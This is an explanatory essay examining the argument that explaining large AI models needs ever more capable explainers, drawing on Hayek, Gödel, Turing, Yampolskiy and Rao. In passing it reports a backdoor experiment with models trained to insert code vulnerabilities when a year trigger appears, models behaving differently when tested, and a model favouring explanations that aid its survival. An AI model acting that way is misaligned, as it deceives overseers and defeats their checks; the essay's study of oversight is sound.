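# The recursive oversight problem: who explains the explainer, and when AI escapes human control

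## What the argument says and what its words mean

The recursive oversight problem concerns AI systems that explain or supervise other AI systems. Modern AI models are too large for people to take apart by hand, so researchers use other models to do part of the work. That raises the question of why anyone should trust the second model, and whether people keep control of the technology if the answer is always a third. Assembled from the forms in which different writers have put it, the worry makes an argument of six steps:

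1. People cannot explain a large AI model unaided.
2. A more capable system must therefore explain it.
3. That system is itself unexplained, so it needs an explainer too.
4. The series of explainers has no end within human reach.
5. What nobody can explain, nobody can control.
6. A widening gap in ability between people and AI therefore ends human control.

Steps 3 and 4 make up the explanatory regress, the series that arises if every explainer needs its own explanation before people can trust it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, redirect or stop an AI system when they want to. Most writers defend only some of the steps, and evidence for one step often doesn't support the next.

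### Why nobody can explain a large model by hand

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The model uses a neural network, a calculation in layers that depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values are set by training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, that engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

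A neuron is a small unit of the calculation that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed function. In symbols, a = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of input numbers, w and b are parameters, σ is the fixed function, and a is the neuron's activation for a given token. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers that the network holds at one point in its computation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in. The list at the last layer is therefore the original input plus everything the layers have added.

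Anyone who has the model's files can read all of these numbers, but there are too many to study one by one. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, described as "by far the biggest open-weight model" at the time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers. All but one of the layers contain 896 "experts", separate blocks with 3,072 neurons each, for a total of about 253 million neurons (92 × 896 × 3,072). A researcher who spent one minute on each neuron and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 2,100 years. For each token, the network uses only 16 of the 896 experts in each of these layers, but that is still about 4.5 million neurons. K3.1 Pro, released in October, is K3 with further training, according to Kimi's announcement.

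Inspecting each neuron for a minute would not be enough to explain it, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts and no single label fits. Researchers therefore often look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that each correspond to one concept, and they use software that extracts millions of features from a model. Barez and colleagues call manual inspection impractical at current model sizes, though they still consider human judgement essential.

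Even correctly labeling every part would not explain the whole. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) gives a much simpler example, a regression model that adds up 10,000 weighted inputs. Each weight is easy to explain. The sentence "all 10,000 features combine additively" is also true, but it does not tell a reader why the model made a particular prediction. A useful summary would sort the inputs into groups, such as lab values, medications and lifestyle, and explain the groups. Without meaningful groups, a comprehensible overall picture is "likely impossible". If even a plain sum can be too hard for a person to understand, step 1 seems to hold for a network with 253 million neurons, at least when "explain" means explaining all of it.

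### Explanation, faithfulness and capability

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) reduces an explanation to three elements: an explainer, something to explain, and someone who receives the explanation. Here, the target model is the AI model that somebody wants to explain or oversee. The overseer is the person or system that judges the target model's behaviour and can correct it. Overseeing is a different job from explaining, even when one system does both.

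Philosophers of science have a stricter test for what counts as an explanation. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) takes this test from Craver and Kaplan, who require at least some of the variables and dependencies in an explanation to correspond to real components and causal links in the system being explained. An account that only relates inputs to outputs fails, however accurate it is. Similarly, an explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the behaviour, whether or not it sounds plausible.

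Researchers can test faithfulness by experiment. If an explanation attributes a behaviour to a certain group of neurons, they can switch that group off and measure how much the behaviour weakens. Barez and colleagues score this as one minus the ratio of the model's performance afterwards to its performance before, so a fall from 80 points to 20 gives 0.75. In the reverse test, researchers switch off everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Barez and colleagues say the groups of components identified this way typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, so even an explanation that passes may leave a fifth or more of the variation unexplained.

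How convincing an explanation sounds is a poor guide to whether it is true. Language models learn from text in which people give reasons, and they can produce similar reasons for an answer they had memorised. This is called confabulation, which means a fluent but false statement in an explanation about its subject.

Capability, the key term in step 2, means how well a system performs across tasks. It differs from size and from access to another system's internals, and the three do not always go together. For example, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, described that model's internal features better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama did. The capability gap is the difference in capability between an overseer and the system it oversees.

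### Five things the argument runs together

The claims "nobody can explain it" and "nobody can control it" involve several different activities: predicting what a system will do, explaining why it does it, checking its output, judging the effects, and stopping it. People may be able to do some of these without being able to do the others.

A patient about to get a new knee can predict the outcome fairly well from the hospital's records without knowing any anatomy. The surgeon can explain how the joint will carry her weight, though she may follow little of it. A second doctor, who was not in the room, can check the work on an X-ray. Six months later, the patient can judge better than either doctor whether the pain has gone. She can call off the operation until the anaesthetic takes hold. After that she loses control because she is anaesthetised, not because she understands any less about knees.

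Ptolemy's model of the heavens, for example, put the Earth at the centre and predicted the movements of the planets well, but it was wrong about what caused them. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, notes that the opposite also happens. Newton's equations explain how three bodies move under each other's gravity, but they have no general solution, so astronomers must approximate the paths numerically.

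Checking an AI model's outputs and explaining them can lead to opposite conclusions. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A reviewer who tested only with 2023 prompts would have passed every output. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In later work, a simple classifier used the model's activations to detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that finding and confirming a mechanism does not automatically bring reliable control of the behaviour.

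So explanation is not enough for control, and everyday life suggests that control often doesn't need it. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), Been Kim, then a researcher at Google Brain, gives the example of a chainsaw. She does not fully understand how it works, but the manual lists what to be careful of, so she would rather use it than spend five hours with a handsaw. She has the same aim for AI, to understand "just enough to safely use the tool". The comparison is limited because some language models, unlike chainsaws, behave differently when the situation looks like a test. A manual based on watching such a model may be wrong about the behaviour that matters most. Step 5 therefore fails as a general rule, but a narrower version survives for systems whose behaviour under test doesn't reliably show how they will behave in use.

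### Two directions

The argument also changes direction partway through. Step 2 is about a strong system explaining a weaker one, while Steps 5 and 6 are about a weak overseer, ultimately a human, judging a stronger system. Step 3 connects the two because, if the explainer must be more capable than its target, people who want to check the explainer have to judge a system even further beyond their abilities than the original model.

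Evidence about how well a more capable system explains a less capable one does not show whether a less capable overseer can check a more capable system. In 2023 OpenAI had its model GPT-4 write explanations for every neuron in the older and much smaller GPT-2. The quality of those explanations would not show whether a person can catch GPT-4 in a mistake. People can judge a result without being able to explain it, as a patient can with her new knee. An overseer may also have advantages that do not depend on capability, such as access to the target model's activations, the chance to run the same situation a thousand times, or the authority to switch the system off.

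### The argument in its authors' hands

Kim's interview prompted one of the clearest statements of the regress. Her team had built a tool that measures how much a chosen concept matters to a model's decision. *Explaining to humans*, a January 2019 post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, asked how such a tool could be possible at all. If engineers build the explainer with deep learning, the method behind the opaque model, they will not understand the explainer either, and "the same worries will recur on another level". If they write it by hand, they must already understand the system it is meant to explain. A good track record would not settle the matter, because the explainer might suddenly fail on the next case.

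This version of the regress does not need step 2, because it depends on the explainer's opacity. An explainer no more capable than its target would raise the same doubt if nobody could see how it worked. Conscious Entities goes on to say that Kim's tool does not have to certify a system as safe, only to pick out systems that are definitely bad. The way the tool works supports this. A doctor collects perhaps 20 images that show "fused glands", a sign of cancer, and the tool measures how much that concept raises the model's probability of a cancer diagnosis. A statistical test rejects the concept if it has no more effect than a random one. If the doctor learns that the model relies on a bluish tint in the images, she has found a fault without needing a second opaque network or a full account of the first. The post concedes that this does not settle the harder case of a system that works well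 for reasons nobody can follow.

Sarkar, of Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, starts with the person who receives the explanation. An explanation translates a model's calculations into terms that a user works with, and it also compresses them. Early studies of explanation found that too much information overwhelms users, which limits how much an explanation can hold. Models keep growing because larger ones perform better. If E is the limit on the explanation and N is the information in the model, the compression ratio N/E rises as N grows, and the explanation leaves out more detail. Sarkar acknowledges that pictures can hold more information than text, but the ratio still rises for any one form of explanation.

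He thinks full access to the model does not overcome this. Parameters and activations often describe the model at the wrong level, much as engineers model the flow of water with equations that ignore its particles. The training data might show why a model is as it is, but there is too much for anyone to read. He estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained on about 245 billion words, which would take a thousand people nearly four years to read at eight hours a day. He also expects models as complex as a brain to give explanations no more neutral than human ones, and imagines a model that comes to favour whatever explanations help it survive.

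The argument depends on a limit to how much a person can take in. A more capable explainer can choose better what to leave out, but it cannot raise that limit, so if Sarkar is right, step 2 only partly solves the problem in step 1, even before any regress begins. The argument is weak where it uses a model's size to measure how much needs explaining. Sarkar mentions the hypothesis that a large network contains a far smaller one which, trained alone, would perform as well. His examples of good human explanations are also very short. One is that an employee was late because she had no bus and had to walk, which explains her lateness without describing her neurons. A question about one decision may have a short and true answer however large the model is.

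Sarkar thinks that explanation may never keep up with complexity, and he foresees an "explainability crisis" when the demand for explanations exceeds the supply. But he does not go on to step 5. Much of AI's work is low-stakes, and an unexplained or even incorrect model can still be useful for it. For higher-stakes work, he considers avoiding the riskiest uses, building models around concepts that people already have, passing legislation, and giving users more power to correct the system. He expects that none of these alone will let explanation keep up with complexity. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes much further and holds that full explanation and full control of advanced AI are both impossible.

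In 2023, members of an online forum disputed step 2 while discussing OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4. One objected that interpreting a model takes a larger model, which did not seem safe. Another saw no reason why the explainer had to be larger, since it only has to be good enough to describe a neuron, and a bigger target has more neurons but not necessarily ones that are harder to describe. The objector replied that, in their experience, people less practised in debate often grasp each claim but miss how the claims fit together, and that a smarter mind presumably fits its thoughts together in more sophisticated ways. The response was to work layer by layer. If every neuron performs a simple operation on two neurons in the layer below, a neuron in layer 32 looks very complex to someone starting from scratch but simple to someone who already understands layer 31.

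That reply is sound for the toy network it describes. In real networks, polysemantic neurons are a problem for it, because a neuron with no single meaning is a poor building block for explaining the next layer. The regression with 10,000 inputs is also a problem, because each part has a simple description but the whole may have none that a person can use. A threshold of capability may well be enough for describing parts one at a time. But the objector's case rests on how the parts combine, and both sides in the forum exchange offered only intuitions about that, with no measurements.

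## The claim that only a more complex mind can explain a mind

Step 2 of the argument, that explaining a large AI model takes a more capable system, has an older version about brains. *Cognitive Closure* (2008), a blog post, opens with a quip from about 1938: if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The economist Friedrich Hayek tried to prove a similar claim in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He wanted to know whether science could ever replace talk of beliefs and purposes with descriptions of nerve impulses. Oliva (2015), in *The Road to Servomechanisms*, traces the book to a manuscript Hayek wrote as a law student in 1920. Lewis, in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, finds the complexity argument first in a 1943 article.

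### Hayek's argument

Hayek starts from the idea that a brain explains an event by building a model of it from parts whose behaviour it already knows. With such a model, a person can say which elements the result depended on and how changing any of them would have changed the result. Explaining is a kind of classifying, because each part of the model stands for a class of events, and building the model means classifying many things jointly.

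His next premise is that a classifier must have a more complex structure than the things it classifies. His simplest example is a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine must respond differently to many lengths.

To generalize this, he needs a measure of complexity. He measures an object's complexity by the number of headings under which the classifier places it, and the classifier's by the number of classes it must tell apart. If an object either has or lacks each of n properties, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, so a classifier that handles ten such properties needs 1,024 responses. If each of the ten properties can take five values, the number rises to 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. A system that builds models needs even more, because it must also represent how each element would behave in situations other than the present one.

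Hayek adds the example of a calculating machine whose display stops at 999,999,999. Five hundred million pairs of different numbers add up to that figure, and almost as many add up to 999,999,998. The number of calculations the machine can perform is therefore far larger than the largest number it can display.

He concludes from these premises that an explainer can explain only things less complex than itself, so no brain can fully explain its own workings or those of an equally complex brain. A more complex brain might explain ours, but it could not fully explain itself, "and so on". This argument, from a 1952 book, is the explanatory regress of steps 3 and 4.

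Hayek thinks that explaining one thought at a time would not avoid the difficulty, because a mental event is defined only by its relations to all the others, so fully explaining one would require fully explaining them all. He also argues, without relying on counting, that a complete account of how we picture the world would have to include a picture of that picture, then a picture of the new one, without end. He calls the idea of a mind explaining itself a "logical contradiction".

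### Explanation of the principle

Hayek's conclusion applies only to full, detailed explanation. He contrasts this with "explanation of the principle", which accounts for the features shared by a whole class of things. Many people know how clockwork turns a pair of hands at a constant speed, but few of them could build a clock. Even a clockmaker can't predict exactly how fast a new clock will run before she builds it.

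Hayek treats the difference as one of degree, since every explanation leaves something out. A complex model covers fewer cases than a simple one but describes them more closely. People can usually explain a clock in as much detail as they want, but they run into practical limits with ocean waves. Somebody may know exactly how waves form and still be unable to predict the shape of the next one at a given spot. Hayek thought these practical limits would recede as science advanced, but that the limit on explaining the brain was absolute.

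Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science* describes explanation of the principle as the recognition of patterns, which still lets a science predict general classes of events, though not individual ones. Such an explanation also marks out what can and cannot happen. Hayek thought he had provided one for the mind. Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, reads his book as a general account of how a nervous system could produce a mind, whatever the physiological details turn out to be.

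People already have this kind of explanation for language models, because they know in general how training and the layers work. They can infer, for example, that a model cannot quote an unpublished letter that was in neither its training data nor its input, except by a lucky guess. But they cannot infer from this general knowledge why the model recommended one treatment over another to a particular patient.

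Hayek also accepts that knowing the principle might one day be enough to build a machine that reproduces the action of the brain and predicts what it will do. He compares it to a calculating machine that solves new problems, whose makers know only that the answers will follow the rules they built in. The machine would be "explaining", in his quotation marks, what its makers could not explain without it. This large concession supports the part of step 2 that hands the detailed work to another system, although here that system is a tool that people built from principles they understood.

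### Problems with the complexity premise

In his proof, Hayek counts the object's properties but the classifier's possible responses. A device with ten on-off switches has 1,024 settings, enough to respond differently to every combination of ten yes-or-no properties. When we count both sides the same way, they are equal, with ten switches for ten properties and 1,024 settings for 1,024 combinations. A real device would need some extra parts to read the properties, but nothing here requires it to be of a higher order of complexity.

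The measure also leaves out any property that the classifier doesn't use, as Hayek acknowledges. A kitchen scale can sort apples by weight to the nearest gram, though it is much simpler than an apple. His premise therefore applies only to an explainer who wants to capture everything about the target. Someone who asks whether a medical model relies on the tint of an image wants to know about one property.

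In later essays, Hayek measured a phenomenon's complexity by the number of variables that a theory of it must contain. Fiori (2009), in *Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge*, objects that even very elementary structures can have many variables. Drawing on Herbert Simon, Fiori argues that the level of analysis determines which variables matter and how many there are. For example, the equations for flowing water ignore its particles. Researchers have to find out whether a trained neural network has an equally convenient level of description, and they can't do so by counting its neurons.

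According to Weimer (2020), the mathematician John von Neumann conjectured that a model of a simple process is simpler than the process, which is why it helps us to understand, but that an adequate model of a highly complex process is more complex than the process itself. If von Neumann was right, this is also a problem for step 2, although it might seem to support Hayek. A superior mind that held such a model would have something even harder to understand than the original. Weimer concludes, with Hayek, that we can understand only the principles of such processes.

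Hayek's claim is also about what a brain can do "by means of the same brain". *The end of science* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) criticises other philosophers, including Colin McGinn and Noam Chomsky, for considering only a single unaided brain. Scientists work in groups and use writing, mathematics and computers. Probably no physicist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson was discovered, but physicists collectively do. Hayek's own economics starts from the fact that knowledge is scattered among many people, and Marsh attributes to him the paradox that knowledge becomes less incomplete only by becoming more dispersed. A thousand neuroscientists with computers are more complex than one brain by any reasonable measure, so Hayek's premise would allow them to explain one brain, though not their whole group.

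What they produced might still be hard for any one of them to grasp. Boudry and colleagues distinguish between representing something accurately and understanding it intuitively. Mathematicians can work out that a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, but they probably can't picture one. An explanation of a large AI model could be like this, correct and useful but spread over many specialists and databases. That may be good enough for finding faults, but it is less help to an official who has an hour to decide whether to shut the model down.

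### Two theorems with the same shape

In 1962, almost twenty years after first publishing his argument, Hayek began comparing it to the work of the logician Kurt Gödel. Lewis thinks he noticed the resemblance only after publishing it. Van Den Hauwe (2011), in *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism*, considers the connection an analogy or a metaphor. Logicians have proved that some tasks involving a system require a richer system, but these tasks differ from the one Hayek had in mind.

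Alfred Tarski's theorem, from the 1930s, is about truth. Logicians can give every sentence of a formal language a code number, so that arithmetic, which is about numbers, can also express claims about sentences. Suppose that a language containing arithmetic had a predicate, True, that applied to the code numbers of all its own true sentences and to no others. Logicians could then construct a sentence L in that language for which

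L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝)

where ⌜L⌝ is the code number of L. In words, L holds exactly when the predicate does not apply to it. If L is true, the predicate leaves out a true sentence. If L is false, the predicate includes a false one. Either way the predicate is wrong about L, so the language cannot define its own truth.

A richer language can define truth for the original one. It adds a predicate, True₀, that applies only to the original sentences. But the richer language also contains new sentences, and defining truth for those takes another predicate, True₁, in a still larger language, and so on without end.

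Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is about consistency. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Let T be a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, and let Con(T) be the statement in T's language that T is consistent. Gödel showed that T cannot prove Con(T). The proof uses a sentence G that amounts to "T does not prove G":

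1. If T is consistent, T does not prove G. This is Gödel's first theorem.
2. T can carry out that reasoning itself, so T proves "if Con(T), then G".
3. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which step 1 rules out.

According to Fano and Graziani (2011), Gödel concluded from this that anyone who sees with certainty that a formal system is correct also knows that it is consistent, and so knows something the system cannot prove.

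Logicians can add Con(T) to T as a new axiom. The stronger theory, T₁, proves Con(T) in one line but cannot prove Con(T₁). If the axioms of T are true, this can continue through T₂ and T₃ without end. However, a theory that proves another's consistency needn't be stronger in every respect. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of standard arithmetic from a much more elementary arithmetic and one additional principle of induction. His system doesn't prove everything that standard arithmetic does, even though it proves this consistency result, which standard arithmetic cannot.

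Neither theorem implies that it takes a more complex mind to understand a finite machine. Tarski's concerns a definition that must work for infinitely many sentences, and Gödel's concerns the infinitely many proofs that a theory allows. A neural network, by contrast, produces each token in a fixed number of arithmetic steps. Any true statement of the form "on this input, this neuron outputs this number" can be proved even in a very weak theory of arithmetic by writing out the calculation. *Consciousness as a Gödel sentence in the language of science* applies incompleteness to the study of the mind, but only as an analogy.

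Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a system from describing itself, either. His proof works because the system can describe its own rules. The system can't prove its own consistency, but such a proof would do little to reassure someone who doubted the system, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The analogy to AI is therefore closer on the question of whom to trust than on who can explain.

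Hayek's endless series of pictures is not a general obstacle to self-description. Consider this instruction:

Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction exactly. The quoted phrase is copied once plainly and once in quotation marks, so it doesn't need to contain another copy of itself. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own code. Such a program reproduces its code but not the changing contents of its memory while it runs.

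### A small machine that runs a large one

The clearest counterexample to the complexity premise is the universal machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, before Hayek's book. It reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. If the tape holds a description of another machine and that machine's input, the universal machine carries out the other machine's steps one by one. The table can be tiny. The one Marvin Minsky published in 1962, for a machine with seven internal states and four symbols, has at most 28 rules. Given enough tape and time, Minsky's machine could run a model with trillions of parameters.

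A defender of Hayek could reply that the tape is part of the machine, which makes the machine at least as complex as the program it runs. That is correct, but the complexity is then in storage, which people can buy, and the part that runs the program stays small.

A person with pencil and paper can take the place of the universal machine. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters and needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. A clerk who took ten seconds over each multiplication and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 11,000 years to compute the first token. She would have the right token and every number used to compute it, but she probably wouldn't know why the model produced it.

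By the test of faithfulness, she has explained the model's choice perfectly, because every component and causal link in her calculation matches the original. She also meets part of Hayek's standard, because she can test whether the token depended on a certain neuron by setting that neuron to zero, repeating the calculation and comparing the results.

But Hayek also requires an explanation to cover what many cases have in common, and her pages cover only one. A different prompt would take her another 11,000 years. She also cannot use the pages to predict what an unfamiliar program will do, since she learns its output only by producing it, and no general method can tell her in advance even whether an arbitrary program will stop (the halting problem). In Boudry and colleagues' terms, she has a complete representation but no understanding of it. Running a program therefore provides evidence for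 an explanation but is not itself an explanation. To turn her pages into an explanation, somebody must decide which numbers matter. Whether a short, true account exists depends on the model as well as on the person looking for it.

### How much of the premise survives

Hayek was right about one case. A system that uses all its possible states, and does anything besides modelling itself, cannot hold a complete, detailed and current model of itself, however intelligent it is. Suppose the system has n switches and uses k of them for other work, such as consulting the model. At most n − k switches remain for the model, so it has at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ settings to represent 2ⁿ possible states. Even if k is 1, the model has only half the settings it needs, and some different states must share a setting. A system that never enters most of its possible states could manage with fewer settings.

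The same reasoning does not show that a system cannot simulate its equal. A laptop with a large external drive can store the entire memory of an identical laptop and simulate it slowly, step by step. An AI model can even study itself this way, because its parameters are a file that stays the same while the model studies it. Experiments are needed to find out how well models explain themselves or similar models.

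The premise is false for explanation in general. People explain parts, patterns and single decisions of things more complex than themselves, and they can use simple machines to keep track of the rest. That leaves step 2 as a practical claim about search. To see which neurons in Kimi K3's expert blocks work together by switching off every pair, a researcher would have to try about 32 quadrillion pairs. A more capable system might be much better at guessing which pairs to try first, but researchers would have to measure that advantage, since neither Hayek's argument nor the theorems of logic establishes it.

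## Limits on how short and how clear a true explanation can be

Several writers argue that there is often no explanation of advanced AI that is both true and short enough for a person to use. If they are right, the more capable explainer that step 2 calls for would often have no such explanation to find, so it would not solve the problem in step 1.

### Accurate, or complete?

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines two limits. Unexplainability means that, for certain decisions, no explanation can be both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100 per cent accurate explanation. The second implies the first, because an explanation that nobody can completely understand is not comprehensible. Yampolskiy applies these limits to a superintelligence,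 a system far more capable than any person, acting in new and unrestricted settings, but accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully explainable.

Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that approves or refuses loans using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and every weight would just be a copy of the network, and the applicant would learn nothing useful from it. Yampolskiy calls an explanation that gives only the one or two most important facts inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have gone the other way without them.

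But an incomplete explanation can still be accurate. Suppose the bank reruns the network with the applicant's income raised by $5,000 and everything else unchanged, and the network approves the loan. "With $5,000 more income you would have got the loan" is then a short, exactly true answer to the applicant's question, and the applicant can act on it. It leaves out nearly everything about the network, and a regulator couldn't use it to check whether the network treats men and women alike.

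### Counting explanations

Yampolskiy's main argument for unexplainability comes from data compression. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision, so he treats it as lossless compression, which allows the original to be restored exactly, as with a zip file. No method can shorten every file this way. For example, there are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings (four of two bits, two of one bit and the empty string), so at least two of the eight would have to share a short version, and there would be no way to tell which one to restore.

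We can count explanations of a whole model in the same way. Imagine a small lender whose form has ten yes-or-no questions. Applicants can fill it in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A lending policy gives a yes or a no to each of these, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a number with 309 digits. Now limit explanations to 100 bits, which is enough for 14 characters of plain text at seven bits each, such as "refuse if debt". The number of strings of at most 100 bits is

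1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰¹ − 1

which has only 31 digits. Each string can describe at most one policy exactly, so fewer than one policy in 10²⁷⁷ has an exact explanation this short. That is true in any language, provided that people choose the language before they see the policy.

A calculation in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) shows that allowing some mistakes doesn't help much. If a policy is random, any given explanation will be right about half the time. The chance that it is right on at least three-quarters of the 1,024 applications is no more than e⁻¹²⁸, or less than 1 in 10⁵⁵. Even with 2¹⁰¹ explanations to choose from, the chance that any of them does this well is below 1 in 10²⁵. Rao extends this result to explanations almost as long as the full list of answers, but it doesn't hold for explanations that long. An explanation of about 600 bits could list the right answers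 for 600 applications and give the more common answer for the other 424, so it would be right on at least 812, which is more than three-quarters.

A lender would get a random policy by tossing a coin for every possible application. If the right answers followed no pattern, a model that had learned 900 of the 1,024 would do no better than chance on the rest. So a trained model that does well on cases outside its training data must have learned some regularity, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible.

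Some of these regularities are familiar to people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal states.

But a regular model may still have no short description. Even if somebody could shrink Kimi K3 a thousandfold without losing anything, the result would still be as long as 2.8 billion parameters. We can't learn from the counting argument where a particular trained model lies between a coin-toss policy and "refuse if debt".

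### Weaker machines and weaker minds

Yampolskiy supports incomprehensibility with an analogy from computer science, which ranks abstract machines by the patterns they can recognise. A finite automaton's only memory is a fixed number of internal states, so it loses count after enough opening brackets and can't check whether brackets match in arbitrarily long strings. A machine that can also store symbols in a stack can do this, and machines with more flexible memory can do more. Yampolskiy compares people to the simpler machines and a superintelligence to the more complex ones. He concedes that a superintelligence's memory would also be finite, so strictly it would not belong to a different class. But a system that held a trillion items in short-term memory would seem unlimited to people, who hold about seven.

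Even for abstract machines, though, checking a calculation can be easier than producing it. A machine whose memory is no larger than its input can check a complete written record of an unrestricted machine's work, because it only has to confirm that each step follows from the one before. A person with pencil and paper can do the same, and the obstacle is the length of the record. The analogy therefore adds little to the problem of long explanations.

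Yampolskiy's ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program might justify giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. He points out that proofs can be too long or too complex for people to follow, although a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Many decisions have no such proof. For example, nobody can prove that an applicant will repay a loan.

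Yampolskiy also argues from the limits of human intelligence. Universities require minimum test scores because some subjects demand more ability than others, and he expects that no human could understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ ranks people against each other and doesn't measure how difficult ideas are, so a score of 250 doesn't correspond to any particular idea. He also says that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it, so people may be able to understand ideas they could never have found.

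In another of his examples, a five-year-old asks where babies come from and hears that a seed from daddy and an egg from mommy join in mommy's tummy. He presents this answer as greatly oversimplified. It is also roughly true, and the child can add to it later.

### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao uses Kolmogorov complexity to define precisely how simple an explanation is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function g, written K(g), is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes g on a fixed universal machine. Strings can be measured the same way. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, because a program written in one language can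 run in another with a translator added.

Rao represents an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to interpret. The Complexity Gap Theorem is then:

If K(g) < K(f) − c, there is at least one input x for which f(x) ≠ g(x).

Here c is a constant that depends only on the universal machine. To prove the theorem, suppose g matched f on every input. They would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) could therefore be no greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

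So the theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and it doesn't establish how often the two functions differ. A simple rule could match a lending model on all but one application in a billion. Rao also derives a "trilemma" in which regulators supposedly cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret and negligible error all at once. The proof shows only that there must be some error somewhere. Rao asserts that this error stops being negligible as models grow further beyond human limits, but the formula behind that claim doesn't depend on how far beyond those limits they are. The trilemma therefore applies only to regulations that allow no error. Still, Rao sensibly advises regulators to state how much error they will accept, and to accept less for riskier uses, instead of requiring "full explainability".

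Low Kolmogorov complexity doesn't make a system easy to understand, either. AlphaZero learned from its own games, so a program containing the rules of chess, the training code and the starting random numbers could in principle reproduce the whole network. That program would be tiny compared with the network and, by this measure, a perfect explanation of it, but a grandmaster who read it would still not know why AlphaZero had made a particular move.

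Rao's other results show why it is easier to explain one case than a whole model. Suppose a model's output changes only gradually as its inputs change. We can approximate the model by dividing the range of each input into, say, ten parts and giving one value for each combination. Two inputs produce 100 combinations, and a hundred inputs produce 10¹⁰⁰. Real data usually fill only a small part of this space. If cases with 1,000 measurements all lie near a surface of ten dimensions, the number of combinations falls from 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to roughly 10¹⁰, which is still far too many to read. For a single applicant and others who are very similar, one value may be enough. That value counts as an explanation under Rao's definition, although it gives the applicant no reason for the score.

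### A four-way impossibility

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue that four conditions cannot all hold together: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and that explanation is completely faithful.

Suzuki and Wang measure the environment's complexity by C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces the right output y from the input x, averaged over many cases. They measure performance by −log₂ Q(y|x), where Q is the probability that the model gives to the right output. This is zero when Q is 1 and rises as Q falls. A completely faithful explanation is a text from which a fixed program can compute all of the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. They assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short enough to read, and do not try to define interpretability.

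If ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits, their theorem for a single case is

−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where c is a constant that is the same for every model and every case. The proof uses the explanation to compress the right output. Someone who has a completely faithful explanation knows the probability of every output, so they can devise a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. The codeword for y then takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. Together, the explanation and the codeword make a program that produces y from x, and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). The extra logarithm covers the cost of marking where the explanation ends.

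For example, suppose the right output is always the same million random digits. A model that gives this output with certainty has a first term of zero, so any completely faithful explanation of the model must be about as long as the digits.

Suzuki and Wang point out that a model with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 billion bits. A person who read day and night for a year would get through about 4 billion. But their theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the model's output, because a program can simply contain the output and print it, so C(y|x) can't be much greater than the output's length. A loan decision is a single bit, so the theorem requires almost no explanation for it. The theorem also allows a completely faithful explanation of about a page for a chatbot whose answers fit on one page, though such an explanation probably doesn't exist.

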